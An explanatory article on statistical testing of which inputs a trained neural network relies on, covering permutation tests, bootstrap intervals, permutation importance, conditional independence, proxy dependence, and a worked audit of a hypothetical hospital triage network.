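# Permutation and Bootstrap Tests of Which Inputs a Neural Network Uses

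## Neural networks, significance tests and resampling

Permutation tests and the bootstrap are statistical methods that assess a number computed from data by recomputing it many times on shuffled or redrawn data. They need few assumptions about the shape of the data, which makes them attractive for neural networks, where the standard formulas of regression analysis often fail. They help determine which inputs a network uses. An input is a variable fed into the network, such as a patient's age. Statisticians call it a covariate, and machine-learning researchers call it a feature.

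One might hope to skip the statistics and simply look inside the network. That mostly fails, for reasons that are visible in the formula.

### Inputs, weights and hidden units

A feedforward network passes numbers in one direction, from inputs to output. The simplest useful kind has one layer of "hidden units" in between. With p inputs x₁, …, xₚ and m hidden units, it computes

hₖ = s(bₖ + w₁ₖx₁ + w₂ₖx₂ + … + wₚₖxₚ), for k = 1, …, m

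f(x) = g(c + a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₘhₘ)

Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of all the inputs, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function s to the result. Often s is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The network then applies an outer function g to a weighted sum of the hidden units to produce its output. When the network predicts a quantity, g leaves the sum unchanged. When it predicts a probability, g is usually the logistic function. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs are close to the known outcomes. Deeper networks have more layers of hidden units between the inputs and the output.

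Without the curve s, the network reduces to a linear regression, in which each input has one coefficient. McInerney and Burke (2023), in *Feedforward neural networks as statistical models*, fitted both kinds of model to 1,338 American medical insurance records. In their regression, an extra year of age adds about $257 to the predicted annual charges for every customer. Their network, with eight inputs and two hidden units, predicts better (a typical error of about $4,600 against $6,100), but none of its 21 parameters has such a simple interpretation. Each input has two weights, one for each hidden unit: 0.65 and 0.06 for age, 0.02 and 3.49 for body mass index, and −0.11 and 0.06 for being male. The last two weights alone don't show whether the network predicts higher charges for men.

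The slope of the output with respect to input j shows why. When g leaves the sum alone, the slope is

a₁s′₁wⱼ₁ + a₂s′₂wⱼ₂ + … + aₘs′ₘwⱼₘ

where s′ₖ is the steepness of the curve at the point where hidden unit k currently sits. That point depends on every other input, so the effect of one input varies from case to case. In the insurance network, smoking raises the charges of people with a high body mass index far more than those of thin people.

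A second difficulty is that different sets of weights can give the same function. Swapping hidden units 1 and 2, along with their weights, leaves f unchanged. *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) credits this observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. With logistic units, one can also flip the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit and adjust the constant c to compensate. Together, these changes give 2ᵐ × m! sets of weights for the same function with m hidden units, as McInerney and Burke note. That is 8 sets for two hidden units and about 3.7 billion for ten. "The weight from age to hidden unit 1" therefore has no consistent meaning from one training of the same network to another.

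The size of a weight is also weak evidence that a network uses an input. Many modern networks use the curve max(0, z), known as ReLU. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues further changes to these networks that leave the function unchanged. One can multiply a unit's incoming weights and constant by ten and divide its outgoing weight by ten, or split a unit into duplicates that divide its outgoing weight among them. One can also add a pair of identical units with outgoing weights of +1 and −1, which cancel. With such a pair, an input can have enormous weights in a network whose output does not depend on it. A test of input use should therefore be based on the function f, on how well f fits the outcomes, or at the very least on all of an input's weights together.

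### A permutation test on eight patients

In a hypothetical hospital, a network gives each arriving patient an urgency score from 0 to 100. An auditor pulls the records of eight patients, four scanned on a portable scanner and four on the stationary scanner in the radiology department.

| Scanner | Urgency scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Portable | 62, 71, 78, 85 | 74 |
| Stationary | 40, 48, 55, 65 | 52 |

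The means differ by 22 points, but with so few patients, that could be luck. The null hypothesis, the statement we try to refute with the test, is that the eight scores have nothing to do with whether the scanner was portable or stationary.

If the scanner labels are mere tags, the auditor can reassign them. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight patients "portable". Only two of them produce a gap of 22 points or more in favour of the portable scanner: the actual assignment, and the one that swaps the patients with 62 and 65, which gives 23.5. The p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds, is therefore 2/70, or 0.029. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that every other assumption behind the calculation must hold too. An auditor who tried ten comparisons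 and reported the most striking one has broken an assumption, and that alone may explain a small p-value.

Suppose the auditor decided in advance to reject the null hypothesis whenever p is at most 0.05. If the null hypothesis is true, the real arrangement is equally likely to fall in any of the 70 places, and only the top three lead to rejection. The test therefore rejects a true null hypothesis 3 times in 70, a false-positive rate of 4.3%. The auditor also had to choose the direction of the gap in advance. Someone equally interested in a gap the other way must also count the two mirror-image arrangements, which raises p to 4/70, or 0.057, so the test no longer rejects. The same patient data can give either result, depending on whether the test counts one direction or both, which is a good reason not to make too much of the 5% threshold.

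Power is the rate at which a test rejects a null hypothesis that is false. It grows with the size of the real effect and with the number of cases, but it can be zero. With three patients on each of two scanners, there are only 20 arrangements, so the two-sided p-value can never fall below 2/20, and a 5% test would miss any effect, however large. A p-value above 0.05 is therefore poor evidence that a network ignores an input. Greenland and colleagues write that large effects in small studies may be "drowned in noise".

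A p-value is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people constantly read it that way. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found this and related errors in every group, including researchers and teachers of methodology. An audit that reports only a p-value will probably mislead some of its readers.

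A permutation test requires the observations to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis. *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging* defines observations as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same after shuffling. If two of the eight records were scans of the same patient on the same machine, their scores would be similar regardless of any scanner effect, and separating them would create data of a kind the hospital never produces. The auditor would have to move the two records together. When the joint distribution is unchanged by the shuffles used, a theorem in *Exact testing with random permutations* guarantees a false-positive rate no higher than the chosen level, whatever the distribution of the scores.

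Seventy arrangements are easy to list. For twenty patients in each group there are about 138 billion, so in practice the analyst draws some number B of random shuffles and counts those at least as extreme as the real data. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as extreme) / (B + 1)

If 28 of 999 shuffles give a result at least as extreme as the real one, p is (28 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 29/1000. The formula adds one to both counts because the real arrangement is itself one of the possible arrangements, and because the plain fraction, 28/999, rejects too often. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed that with 20 shuffles and a 5% threshold, the plain fraction gives a false-positive rate of 2/21, nearly twice the intended rate. With 1,000 shuffles the excess is trivial for a single test, but not for many. In their example of a study of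 30,000 genes, none of which has any effect, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero, and no later correction for the number of tests can change a zero. A neural network may have as many inputs as that study has genes. The corrected formula is slightly conservative when random shuffles can repeat one another, as they usually can.

### The bootstrap on the same patients

The permutation test checks the hypothesis of no difference but does not estimate how large the difference is. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for that size, roughly the effect sizes that a test at the 5% level would not reject. Over many uses, a 95% procedure should produce intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. The proportion it actually achieves is called its coverage. Coverage describes the procedure, so it does not mean that any single interval has a 95% chance of containing the true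 value.

The bootstrap produces such an interval by treating the sample as if it were the population. The auditor draws four scores *with replacement* from the four portable scores, so a score can appear more than once or not at all. This might give 71, 71, 85 and 62, with a mean of 72.25. The same procedure for the stationary scanner might give 48, 65, 40 and 48, with a mean of 50.25, for a difference of 22.0. Other rounds might give differences of 14.5 or 29. After several thousand rounds, the auditor sorts the differences and removes the lowest and highest 2.5%. For these eight patients, the middle 95% runs from about 10 to 34 points. The standard deviation of the redrawn differences, about 6.3 points, estimates how much the observed difference of 22 would vary from sample to sample.

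*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) applies both methods to a student's record of twenty half-hours of television, in which basic channels carried 2.34 more minutes of advertising than premium ones. The permutation test gave p = 0.005, and the bootstrap gave an interval from 0.87 to 3.84 minutes. The permutation differences centre on zero because shuffling imposes the null hypothesis. The bootstrap imitates the collection of fresh data without imposing that hypothesis, so its differences centre on the observed 2.34.

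Hesterberg also warns that intervals made by cutting off the tails in this way are too short in small samples. For the eight patients, the textbook interval based on Student's t distribution, which allows for small samples, runs from about 4 to 40 points, one and a half times as wide as the bootstrap interval. Four rows represent a population poorly, and resampling them adds no information about it.

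### From weights to shuffled inputs

Early attempts to identify which inputs matter to a neural network used its weights, as in Garson's 1991 method for computing each input's relative importance. Garson's measure did not indicate statistical significance. Olden and Jackson added a randomization test for this in 2002, as *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks* recounts. Even with the test, duplicated and cancelling units can distort a ranking based on weights.

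Two other approaches had already appeared in 2001. In *Statistical Inference, the Bootstrap, and Neural-Network Modeling*, White and Racine (2001) used resampling to test whether an input or group of inputs is irrelevant to a network, and applied the test to foreign exchange rates. Their null hypothesis, as Palma and Sartoris (2016) describe it in *Weak-Form Market Efficiency of the Brazilian Exchange Rate*, is that the slope of the output with respect to the input is zero, so it concerns the function rather than any particular weight.

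The other approach came from outside neural networks, in Breiman's *Random Forests*. A random forest is a set of decision trees that vote, each trained on its own bootstrap sample. To measure a variable's importance, Breiman took the cases each tree had not been trained on, shuffled that variable's values among them, ran them through the tree again, and measured how much the error of the trees' combined vote rose. This rise is now called permutation importance. The procedure doesn't depend on trees, so it also works for a trained network and an evaluation set, meaning cases not used in training. In one example, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their records on 16 votes. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error, and a forest trained on that vote alone did about as well as one trained on all 16.

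The result was less clear for Breiman's diabetes data, where variable 8 ranked second in importance but adding it to the top-ranked variable cut the error only from 29.7% to 29.4%. Breiman explained that the two variables carried some of the same information. The existing forest used variable 8, but a new forest trained without it could be nearly as accurate. Permutation importance measures how much the error rises and does not include a p-value. The shuffling is the same as in the eight-patient test, but a significance test also requires a null hypothesis and a reference distribution.

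### The triage network

Suppose the hospital's network takes in age, blood oxygen, several measurements from a chest scan, and the type of scanner. Staff use the portable scanner for patients too ill to move, so portable scans are associated with severe disease in the training data. A network can then score well on accuracy by relying on the scanner type and making little use of the chest measurements. Such a network can make errors when the hospital buys portable scanners for every ward, or when a gravely ill patient happens to be near the radiology department and is scanned on the stationary machine. Measuring accuracy on old records would not reveal this risk.

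The permutation test on the eight patients gave some reason to think that scores and scanners are related, but it does not show that the network uses the scanner type. Sicker patients get the portable scanner, so even a network that did not use the scanner type would score them higher. The auditor can test this more directly by changing only the scanner entry for the same eight patients and running the network again. If the scores stay the same, the network made no use of the entry for these patients, and the 22 points came from their other inputs. If the scores of the four portable patients drop by 15 points each, the network is using the scanner type as if it were a symptom.

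Even then, we would not know whether the scanner type holds information about the disease beyond what age, oxygen and the scan itself provide. It might, because a nurse's decision not to move a patient reflects a judgement that no measurement records. Rerunning the network on altered entries cannot settle this, because it is a question about patients and hospitals.

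## What an auditor means by "the model uses this input"

People say "the model uses this input" to mean that the network's output responds to the input, that the network's accuracy depends on it, that the input carries information about the outcome, or that the training procedure tends to produce networks that rely on it. The claim can be true in one sense and false in another. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020) warns that practitioners routinely confuse what matters to a model with what matters in the world, and that they have probably made business and medical decisions on that basis.

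### Four null hypotheses

Here xⱼ is the input under test, x₋ⱼ is all the other inputs, Y is the outcome, and f is the fixed network, meaning one trained network whose weights no longer change.

Question (a) is whether the network's output changes with the input. Under the null hypothesis it never does:

f(xⱼ, x₋ⱼ) = f(x′ⱼ, x₋ⱼ) for every case and every pair of values xⱼ and x′ⱼ

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, call this the global functional null. It does not involve the outcome, so an input counts as used whether it makes the scores better or worse. The auditor has to specify what "every case" covers. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that careless shuffling can produce unrealistic cases, such as retired children, and few people care how a network scores those.

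Question (b) is whether the network's accuracy depends on the input. Let L be a measure of error, such as the squared difference between output and outcome, and let X̃ⱼ be a value from the shuffled column. The null hypothesis is that the average error stays the same:

E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] = E[L(Y, f(Xⱼ, X₋ⱼ))]

The left side minus the right side is the permutation importance. If the error changes, some outputs must have changed, so a yes here implies a yes to (a), but a yes to (a) does not imply a yes here. Suppose the triage network adds the last digit of each patient's record number to their score, and the digit has nothing to do with illness. Shuffling the digit gives nine patients in ten a different score, but the average error stays the same because one meaningless addition replaces another.

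Question (c) is whether the input carries information about the outcome beyond what the other inputs carry. The null hypothesis is conditional independence:

Y ⊥ Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ

In words, someone who already knows the other inputs learns nothing more about the outcome from this one. The formula does not contain f. Salem (2026), in *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test*, states that the hypothesis concerns the population and does not depend on any particular predictive model.

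Question (d) is whether the training procedure would usually produce a network that uses the input. Training involves chance, both in the sample of cases and in the random starting weights. Let F be the network from a fresh run, and let U(F) be some measure of use, such as the average change in output. One way to make "usually" exact is the null hypothesis

P(U(F) > t) ≤ 1/2

The threshold t is needed because training almost never sets a weight to exactly zero, so nearly every network uses every input a little. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for importance measures, similarly distinguish an input's importance to one model from its importance to a "learner", the algorithm that produces the models. They average importance over repeated trainings instead of counting networks above a threshold. An interval computed from a single network omits the variation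 between trainings, which *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) treats as a separate source of uncertainty. A regulator who approves a hospital's monthly retraining procedure needs an answer to (d), while a patient who received a score last Tuesday needs an answer about the network that produced it.

| Question | Null hypothesis | Tests that answer it | Retraining |
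|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Does the fixed network's output change with the input? | The output is the same whatever the input's value | Change the entry, hold the others still, compare outputs case by case | None |
| (b) Does its accuracy depend on the input? | Shuffling the input leaves the average error unchanged | Permutation importance, with a p-value or an interval | None |
| (c) Does the input carry information about the outcome beyond the other inputs? | Outcome and input are independent, given the other inputs | Tests of conditional independence; retraining without the input, if both networks come close to the best possible | Depends on the test |
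| (d) Would training usually produce a network that uses it? | At most half of all trainings give a network whose use exceeds t | Retrain on resampled data and measure use in every network | Many times |

### A network that uses the wrong input

Take two normally distributed inputs, X₁ and X₂, each with mean zero and variance one, and with a correlation of 0.9. The outcome is X₁ plus noise that is independent of both. The deployed network computes

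f(x₁, x₂) = 0.9x₂

Such a network could arise by accident if a fault left the X₁ column blank in the training data, because 0.9x₂ would then be the best prediction from what remained.

Once we know X₁, the rest of the outcome is noise, which X₂ does not help predict. A perfect test of conditional independence therefore does not flag X₂. It does flag X₁, because X₁ predicts the outcome better than X₂ alone can. Both results are correct about the data but wrong about the network, which uses only X₂ and would give the same output if someone replaced X₁ with random numbers. More data would not help, because the test is already perfect, and a different network would not change the results, because the hypothesis concerns only the data. Salem ran a real test on a similar case, where X₂ was X₁ plus a little noise. It flagged X₁ every time and wrongly flagged irrelevant inputs in 10% of tests, so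 it mostly gave the answers that would mislead an auditor here.

Tests of the fixed network get it right. Let σ² be the variance of the noise. The network's mean squared error is

σ² + 1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = σ² + 0.19

Shuffling X₂ removes its relation to X₁, so the last term on the left vanishes and the error rises to σ² + 1.81. The permutation importance of X₂ is therefore 1.62, and that of X₁ is exactly zero.

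Conditional permutation gives a different result. It replaces X₂ with a value that is plausible given the same case's X₁. The new value has the same relation to X₁ as the old one, so the average error stays at σ² + 0.19 and X₂ appears not to matter. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, show that if error changes under conditional permutation, the input must carry information beyond the other inputs. X₂ carries none, so the method cannot flag it in any network. The network's outputs do change, by a mean square of about 0.31, but an auditor who looks only at accuracy will not see this. Auditors have a good reason to use conditional permutation, since it avoids implausible cases, but if they keep scoring by accuracy, they have moved part of the way from auditing the network to studying the data.

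Retraining is even more misleading. If an auditor drops X₂ and retrains on complete data, the new network can learn to output x₁, with an error of only σ². Removing the only input that the deployed network uses has then reduced the error by 0.19. Raskutti and colleagues found the same pattern as in Breiman's diabetes data when they simulated pairs of nearly identical inputs, both of which entered the prediction formula. Permutation importance was high for both inputs in a pair, but retraining without either one gave it little importance. As for question (d), an ordinary least-squares fit to 1,000 complete cases, with noise of variance one, would give X₂ a weight between about −0.14 and 0.14 in 95% of runs. Training on complete data would thus usually produce a network that barely uses X₂, even though the deployed network relies on it.

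Conversely, a test of the data can flag an input that the network ignores, even when the network is as good as it can be. In an example by Ewald and colleagues, one input determines the average outcome and another determines only how widely outcomes scatter around that average. The network with the smallest squared error ignores the second input, but a perfect test of the data would flag it. In a hospital, the second input might be a sign that a patient's condition is unstable. An auditor who took the flag as evidence about the network would wrongly conclude that the network responds to instability.

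The two kinds of test should agree when questions (a) and (c) have the same answer. Raskutti and colleagues prove that this happens if the outcome is exactly f(X), without noise, and the other inputs never fully determine the one under test (some smoothness conditions also apply). The result therefore requires the function under study to be the true mechanism. An auditor can hardly assume this, since it is much of what the audit is meant to check.

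Even for a fixed network, shuffling an input can change the error and the output by different amounts. Borgonovo and colleagues show that, for squared error and a perfect predictor, permutation importance equals the mean squared change in output. Here both are 1.62, although the network is imperfect, because its errors happen to be uncorrelated with its outputs. If the network computed 1.8x₂ instead, the importance would be 3.24 and the output change 6.48. If it computed −0.9x₂, reversing the sign of the relationship, shuffling would *lower* the error by 1.62. An auditor who looked only for increases in error would then wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use x₂, even though this network predicts worst of the three.

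### One changed output is proof

The 22-point gap between the portable and stationary patients needed a p-value because eight other patients might have shown a different gap. Question (a) is different when the network is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same entries. If changing only the scanner entry then changes even one patient's score, the null hypothesis that no score ever changes this way is false. Luck in the choice of patients cannot explain this result, because the hypothesis covers all patients. Networks with random outputs need repeated runs and a statistical test.

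A single changed output is enough to show that a deterministic network depends on an input, but a statistical test can miss it. Mazhar and Galhotra (2025), in *CAFÉ*, test whether a network still depends on an input that its owners tried to remove. They change the input in 240 test cases, average the size of the changes in output, and draw bootstrap samples of the cases. Their rule reports influence only if the 5th percentile of the bootstrap averages is above zero. The rule always correctly reports no influence for a deterministic network that ignores the input and everything downstream of it. But if the output changes in only one of the 240 cases, about 37% of bootstrap samples omit that case and average exactly zero, so the 5th percentile is also zero. With two such cases, the share is still about 13%. The rule would therefore miss the influence in both situations.

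Sampling comes back in when nothing changes. Let a probe be a random case together with a random new value for the input, and let q be the share of all such probes that would change the output. One probe shows no change with probability 1 − q, and n independent probes all show no change with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If 3,000 random probes show no change, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of probes would. Had the share been any larger, a run of 3,000 blanks would have had less than a 5% chance.

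In a hospital with 50,000 arrivals a year, 0.1% is 50 patients, and they could all be premature infants. The bound holds only for the population from which the auditor drew the probes. It is also weak protection against a rare trigger that someone planted on purpose, because the auditor needs three million probes to lower the bound to one in a million, while a person who knows the trigger needs only one. It therefore makes sense to also search deliberately for a counterexample, among unusual patients or near the threshold for admission. Cases from this search can prove dependence, but they do not count towards n.

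A change in the third decimal place of a score also proves that the model depends on the input, even if the change is too small to matter. The auditor can therefore count only changes above a threshold, such as five points, as responses. The same arithmetic then bounds the share of probes that produce a change that large. Mazhar and Galhotra leave such a threshold to the practitioner or the governing policy, which seems right, since no calculation can determine how many points matter to a patient.

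The comparison has to be case by case. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of a network that multiplies two independent inputs, the second of which averages zero. Raising the first input raises the output in half the cases and lowers it in the other half, so the average output stays at zero. Slopes can mislead as well. The same researchers examined a network that recognises handwritten digits and found that, for the images it classified most confidently, the slope of the output was close to zero at every pixel. The network uses pixels, but its output had levelled off near certainty, so tiny changes no longer moved it, though larger ones would.

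### Direct use and use through a proxy

So far, "use" has meant direct use, where the output responds to the input's own entry while all the others stay fixed. A network can also depend on an attribute through a proxy, another input that carries information about it. Deleting the attribute's column ends direct use but may leave dependence through proxies largely intact. For this reason, Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises the old idea of fairness through unawareness, which relied on such deletions.

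Mazhar and Galhotra give the example of a lender that forbids its default-risk model to use an applicant's precise location. After the lender retrains the model without the location column, every test that alters only that entry correctly finds no influence. But if an applicant moves and her commute gets longer, her predicted risk changes, because commuting distance is still an input. Mazhar and Galhotra therefore change the attribute, update every input that it affects, and then compare outputs. They tried this on a network that predicted income from census records and had been retrained without the column for sex. Four methods that alter only the attribute's entry all measured exactly zero influence. When the affected inputs were also updated, an estimated 94% of the original influence remained, mostly through a column that records whether someone is a husband or a wife.

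That figure depends on a judgement about which variables affect which. The researchers placed family status after sex in the causal order, so changing a person's sex also changes "husband" to "wife". Few would object to that, but the order is less clear in other cases, such as the two-input example. Suppose now that X₁, which the network does not use directly, is a protected attribute. If X₁ causes X₂, raising X₁ by one unit raises X₂ by 0.9 on average, and the output by 0.81. If X₁ and X₂ instead share a common cause, raising X₁ alone changes neither X₂ nor the output. The data look identical in both situations, so no test of the data can distinguish them.

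Comparing outputs between groups, as the test on eight patients did, avoids the causal question but does not show that the attribute influences the network. In the two-input example, the network's output has a correlation of 0.9 with X₁ whatever the causal relationships are. A difference in outcomes between groups may still be serious. Mazhar and Galhotra applied a group comparison of this kind to simulated insurance data, using models that by construction read neither the attribute nor anything it affects. The comparison flagged 40% of them, because the models still read inputs that were themselves causes of the attribute. Group comparisons can also miss unequal treatment. Ferrara describes models that favour a group through one input and penalise it through another, so that average outcomes are equal.

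An auditor can also look for the proxies themselves. Raskutti and colleagues do this by asking question (c) with the protected attribute in place of the outcome, which tests whether an input carries information about the attribute that the other inputs lack. If two columns each reveal a person's sex completely, neither adds information to the other, so the test detects neither. The test also does not measure whether the network responds to a column, so an auditor would still have to change that column's entries and watch the output.

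The triage network could have the same problem. Even if the hospital deletes the scanner entry, portable machines produce images with their own contrast and grain, and the chest measurements may reflect these differences. In an experiment on 2,000 chest X-rays, Mazhar and Galhotra gave each image the style of one of two hospitals' scanners and trained networks to detect a lung abnormality. The hospital's identity initially shifted the predicted probability by 0.22 on average. Removing the hospital label reduced the shift to 0.04, all of it through the look of the images, but a check on the label alone measured zero.

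### Science and audit

Question (c) is the natural one for someone who wants to use the network to learn about the world. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, a doctor may want to know whether a blood test is worth its cost when other measurements are already available. Learning that one particular network ignores the test would not help the doctor. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) draws the same contrast with genes. Correlated genes that carry the same information about a disease are equally important to a scientist, but an engineer's model may need only some of them.

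Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) tested both aims in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* by comparing two versions of Shapley values, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from the inputs. One version breaks the links between inputs and credits only those that the model reads. The other preserves the links and spreads credit over correlated inputs, including, in one case, a body mass index that the model had never received. For the scientific aim, they used real measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The version that spreads credit found more of the 40. For the audit, they trained a model of loan defaults and let hypothetical applicants reset their highest-ranked inputs to average values. Applicants who followed the version that credits only what the model reads lowered their predicted risk far more, because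 changing an input that the model doesn't read has no effect on its prediction.

An auditor of a deployed network is in the same position as the loan applicant. The network's outputs determine who waits and who is treated, whether or not they reflect anything true about disease, so the auditor should start with (a). Answering (b) then gives an idea of how much of the network's accuracy depends on the input, and so how much may be lost if the input's relation to the outcome changes.

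If the network responds to the scanner type, the hospital's next step depends on whether the scanner type carries information about the outcome that the other inputs lack. If it doesn't, the hospital can retrain the network without it and expect to lose no accuracy. If it does, removing it will make some predictions worse, and the hospital has to weigh that loss against the danger of keeping it.

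## Testing a trained network without retraining it

To find out whether the triage network's scores respond to the scanner type, and whether its accuracy depends on it, an auditor only has to run the network on altered records. The weights can stay secret, and nobody has to train anything again. The procedure is:

1. Set aside an evaluation set of n cases with known outcomes, none of them from the training data.
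2. Run the network on these cases and record each output and its error.
3. Shuffle the column of the input under test, leave the other columns and the outcomes in place, and run the network again.
4. Record how far each output moved and how much each error rose.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for B separate shuffles, average the results, and compute a p-value.
6. Draw bootstrap samples of the cases to get a confidence interval for the average rise in error.

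Write xᵢ for the record of case i, yᵢ for its outcome, and xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ for the same record with the value of the tested input that shuffle b put there. The permutation importance is then

I = average over all i and b of [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

and the mean squared output change is

D = average over all i and b of [f(xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾) − f(xᵢ)]²

Calculating D does not require the outcomes, so an auditor can do it for patients who arrived this morning. Borgonovo and colleagues, who use half of D, note that its population value is zero if and only if the network does not depend on the input.

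For the p-value, Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, use the same formula as in the eight-patient test:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with an average error no higher than the real one) / (B + 1)

If the input helps the network, almost every shuffle makes the error worse, and p is small.

A random shuffle leaves one case, on average, with its own value. This multiplies the expected importance by (n − 1)/n, a reduction of 0.1% for 1,000 cases and 12.5% for eight. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, avoid this bias by giving every case the value of every other case in turn, which takes 999,000 runs of the network for 1,000 cases. Their faster alternative, also unbiased, splits the cases into two halves and swaps values between them, which takes only 1,000 runs.

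### A thousand patients

Suppose the triage network classifies the 1,000 patients in the evaluation set as urgent or not urgent and makes 200 mistakes. Shuffling the scanner column once turns 50 correct answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. The network now makes 230 mistakes, so the error rate rises from 20% to 23%, and the permutation importance of the scanner column is 3 percentage points.

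To estimate how much this figure owes to the choice of patients, the auditor gives each patient a difference of +1 if the answer became wrong, −1 if it became right, and 0 otherwise. The average difference is 0.03, and its standard error is

√(0.07 − 0.03²) / √1000 = 0.263 / 31.6 = 0.0083

or 0.83 points. The 95% interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 0.83, or about 1.4 to 4.6 points. Bootstrapping the 1,000 differences gives nearly the same interval. Both calculations treat the differences as independent, which is only approximately true, because each shuffled value came from another patient in the set.

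An auditor who ignored the pairing and treated 20% and 23% as error rates from two separate groups of 1,000 patients would get a standard error of 1.84 points and an interval from −0.6 to 6.6, which includes zero. The paired calculation is more precise because the 930 patients whose answers stayed the same add almost nothing to its uncertainty.

With only two possible answers, an answer changes exactly when its correctness changes. The shuffle therefore changed 70 answers (7%), which is more than twice the rise in error.

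Adding shuffles reduces the variation due to shuffling, but not the variation due to which patients are in the sample. Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, distinguish two ways to measure the spread. One treats each shuffle as an observation, and the other averages each case over all the shuffles and treats each case as an observation. The function described in *Permutation feature importance*, a section of the scikit-learn manual, returns one importance value per shuffle. An auditor who computed a standard error from those values could make it as small as desired by raising B, without examining any more patients. The cases are therefore the right unit for a claim about future patients.

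### Difference, ratio and range

Fisher and colleagues call the dependence of a network's accuracy on an input "model reliance". They define it as the error after scrambling the input divided by the original error, and note that much of their theory also holds for the difference between the two errors. In the triage example the ratio is 23/20, or 1.15. A ratio of 1 means no reliance. A ratio below 1 means scrambling the input lowers the error, as with the earlier network that reversed the sign of a relationship.

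The ratio depends on how noisy the outcomes are. The earlier network 0.9x₂ has an error of σ² + 0.19, which rises to σ² + 1.81 when x₂ is shuffled. If the noise variance σ² is 1, the ratio is 2.36, and if it is 10, the ratio is 1.16, even though the network and its inputs are the same. The difference is 1.62 either way. An auditor who wants to know how much more error to expect should report the difference, along with the original error so that readers can work out the ratio.

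Networks with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how much they rely on an input. Fisher and colleagues take all the models in a class whose error is at most ε above a reference model's, and report the lowest and highest reliance among them. Developers can drop the input with little loss of accuracy if even the highest reliance is small, but every accurate model in the class relies heavily on the input if even the lowest is large.

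The importance of an input can vary widely among networks of similar accuracy. In the two-input example, take all networks of the form ax₁ + bx₂. The best is x₁ alone, and the error of 0.9x₂ is 0.19 higher. The importance of x₂ in such a network is 1.8b(1 − a), and the network's excess error is (1 − a)² + b² − 1.8b(1 − a). Among networks with an excess error of at most 0.19, the importance of x₂ runs from −0.09 to 1.71. We can therefore tell almost nothing about whether a network relies on x₂ from knowing that its error is within 0.19 of the best.

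Such a range is most useful when the auditor cannot run the network at all. Fisher and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They fitted a broad class of models to the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that race, sex and their unmeasured proxies were probably not the dominant factors. They acknowledge that this conclusion assumes at least one accurate model in their class relies on those inputs as much as COMPAS does. They also described computing the range for neural networks as an open problem. An auditor who can run the deployed network doesn't need the range to measure that network's reliance, but might want it before asking the developer for a replacement.

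### Why rejection and non-rejection are not symmetric

If the network ignores the input, the test never rejects. The proof takes one line. Replacing the input's value changes no output, so every shuffled error equals the real error, all B shuffles enter the count, and

p = (1 + B) / (B + 1) = 1

The false-positive rate is therefore zero, not 5%, for any deterministic network and any evaluation set, no matter how small the set is or how correlated its inputs are. A rejection proves that the network uses the input, but it may do so only on shuffled records that no real patient would have.

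The proof requires the software to count every shuffle whose error is lower than or equal to the real one, including ties. If it counts only strictly lower errors, the count for an ignored input is zero, and 999 shuffles give p = 0.001, which looks like overwhelming evidence that the network uses the input. Small rounding differences can cause the same mistake, because on some hardware the last decimal places of an output vary from run to run. The auditor should therefore round the errors before comparing them.

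Non-rejection is much weaker evidence, because the test can miss an input that the network uses. Suppose the input is pure noise, unrelated to the outcome and the other inputs, but the network uses it anyway. Given the rest of the data, every ordering of the noise column was equally likely. The real error is therefore equally likely to take any place among the B + 1 errors, apart from ties, which only raise p. A 5% test rejects when the real error is among the lowest 5%, which happens at most 5% of the time. Neither a larger evaluation set nor a larger effect on the outputs raises this limit.

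The effect on patients can be severe. Suppose a hospital has two identical admission desks, and arrivals go to whichever is free. A faulty triage network adds 20 points to scores at one desk and subtracts 20 at the other, so two patients in the same condition can get scores 40 points apart. Shuffling the desk column changes half the entries and moves the corresponding scores by 40 points, so D is ½ × 40², or 800. The expected permutation importance is zero, as it was for the last digit of the record number, because the network is just as inaccurate after shuffling. The test therefore cannot show that using the desk makes the network less accurate.

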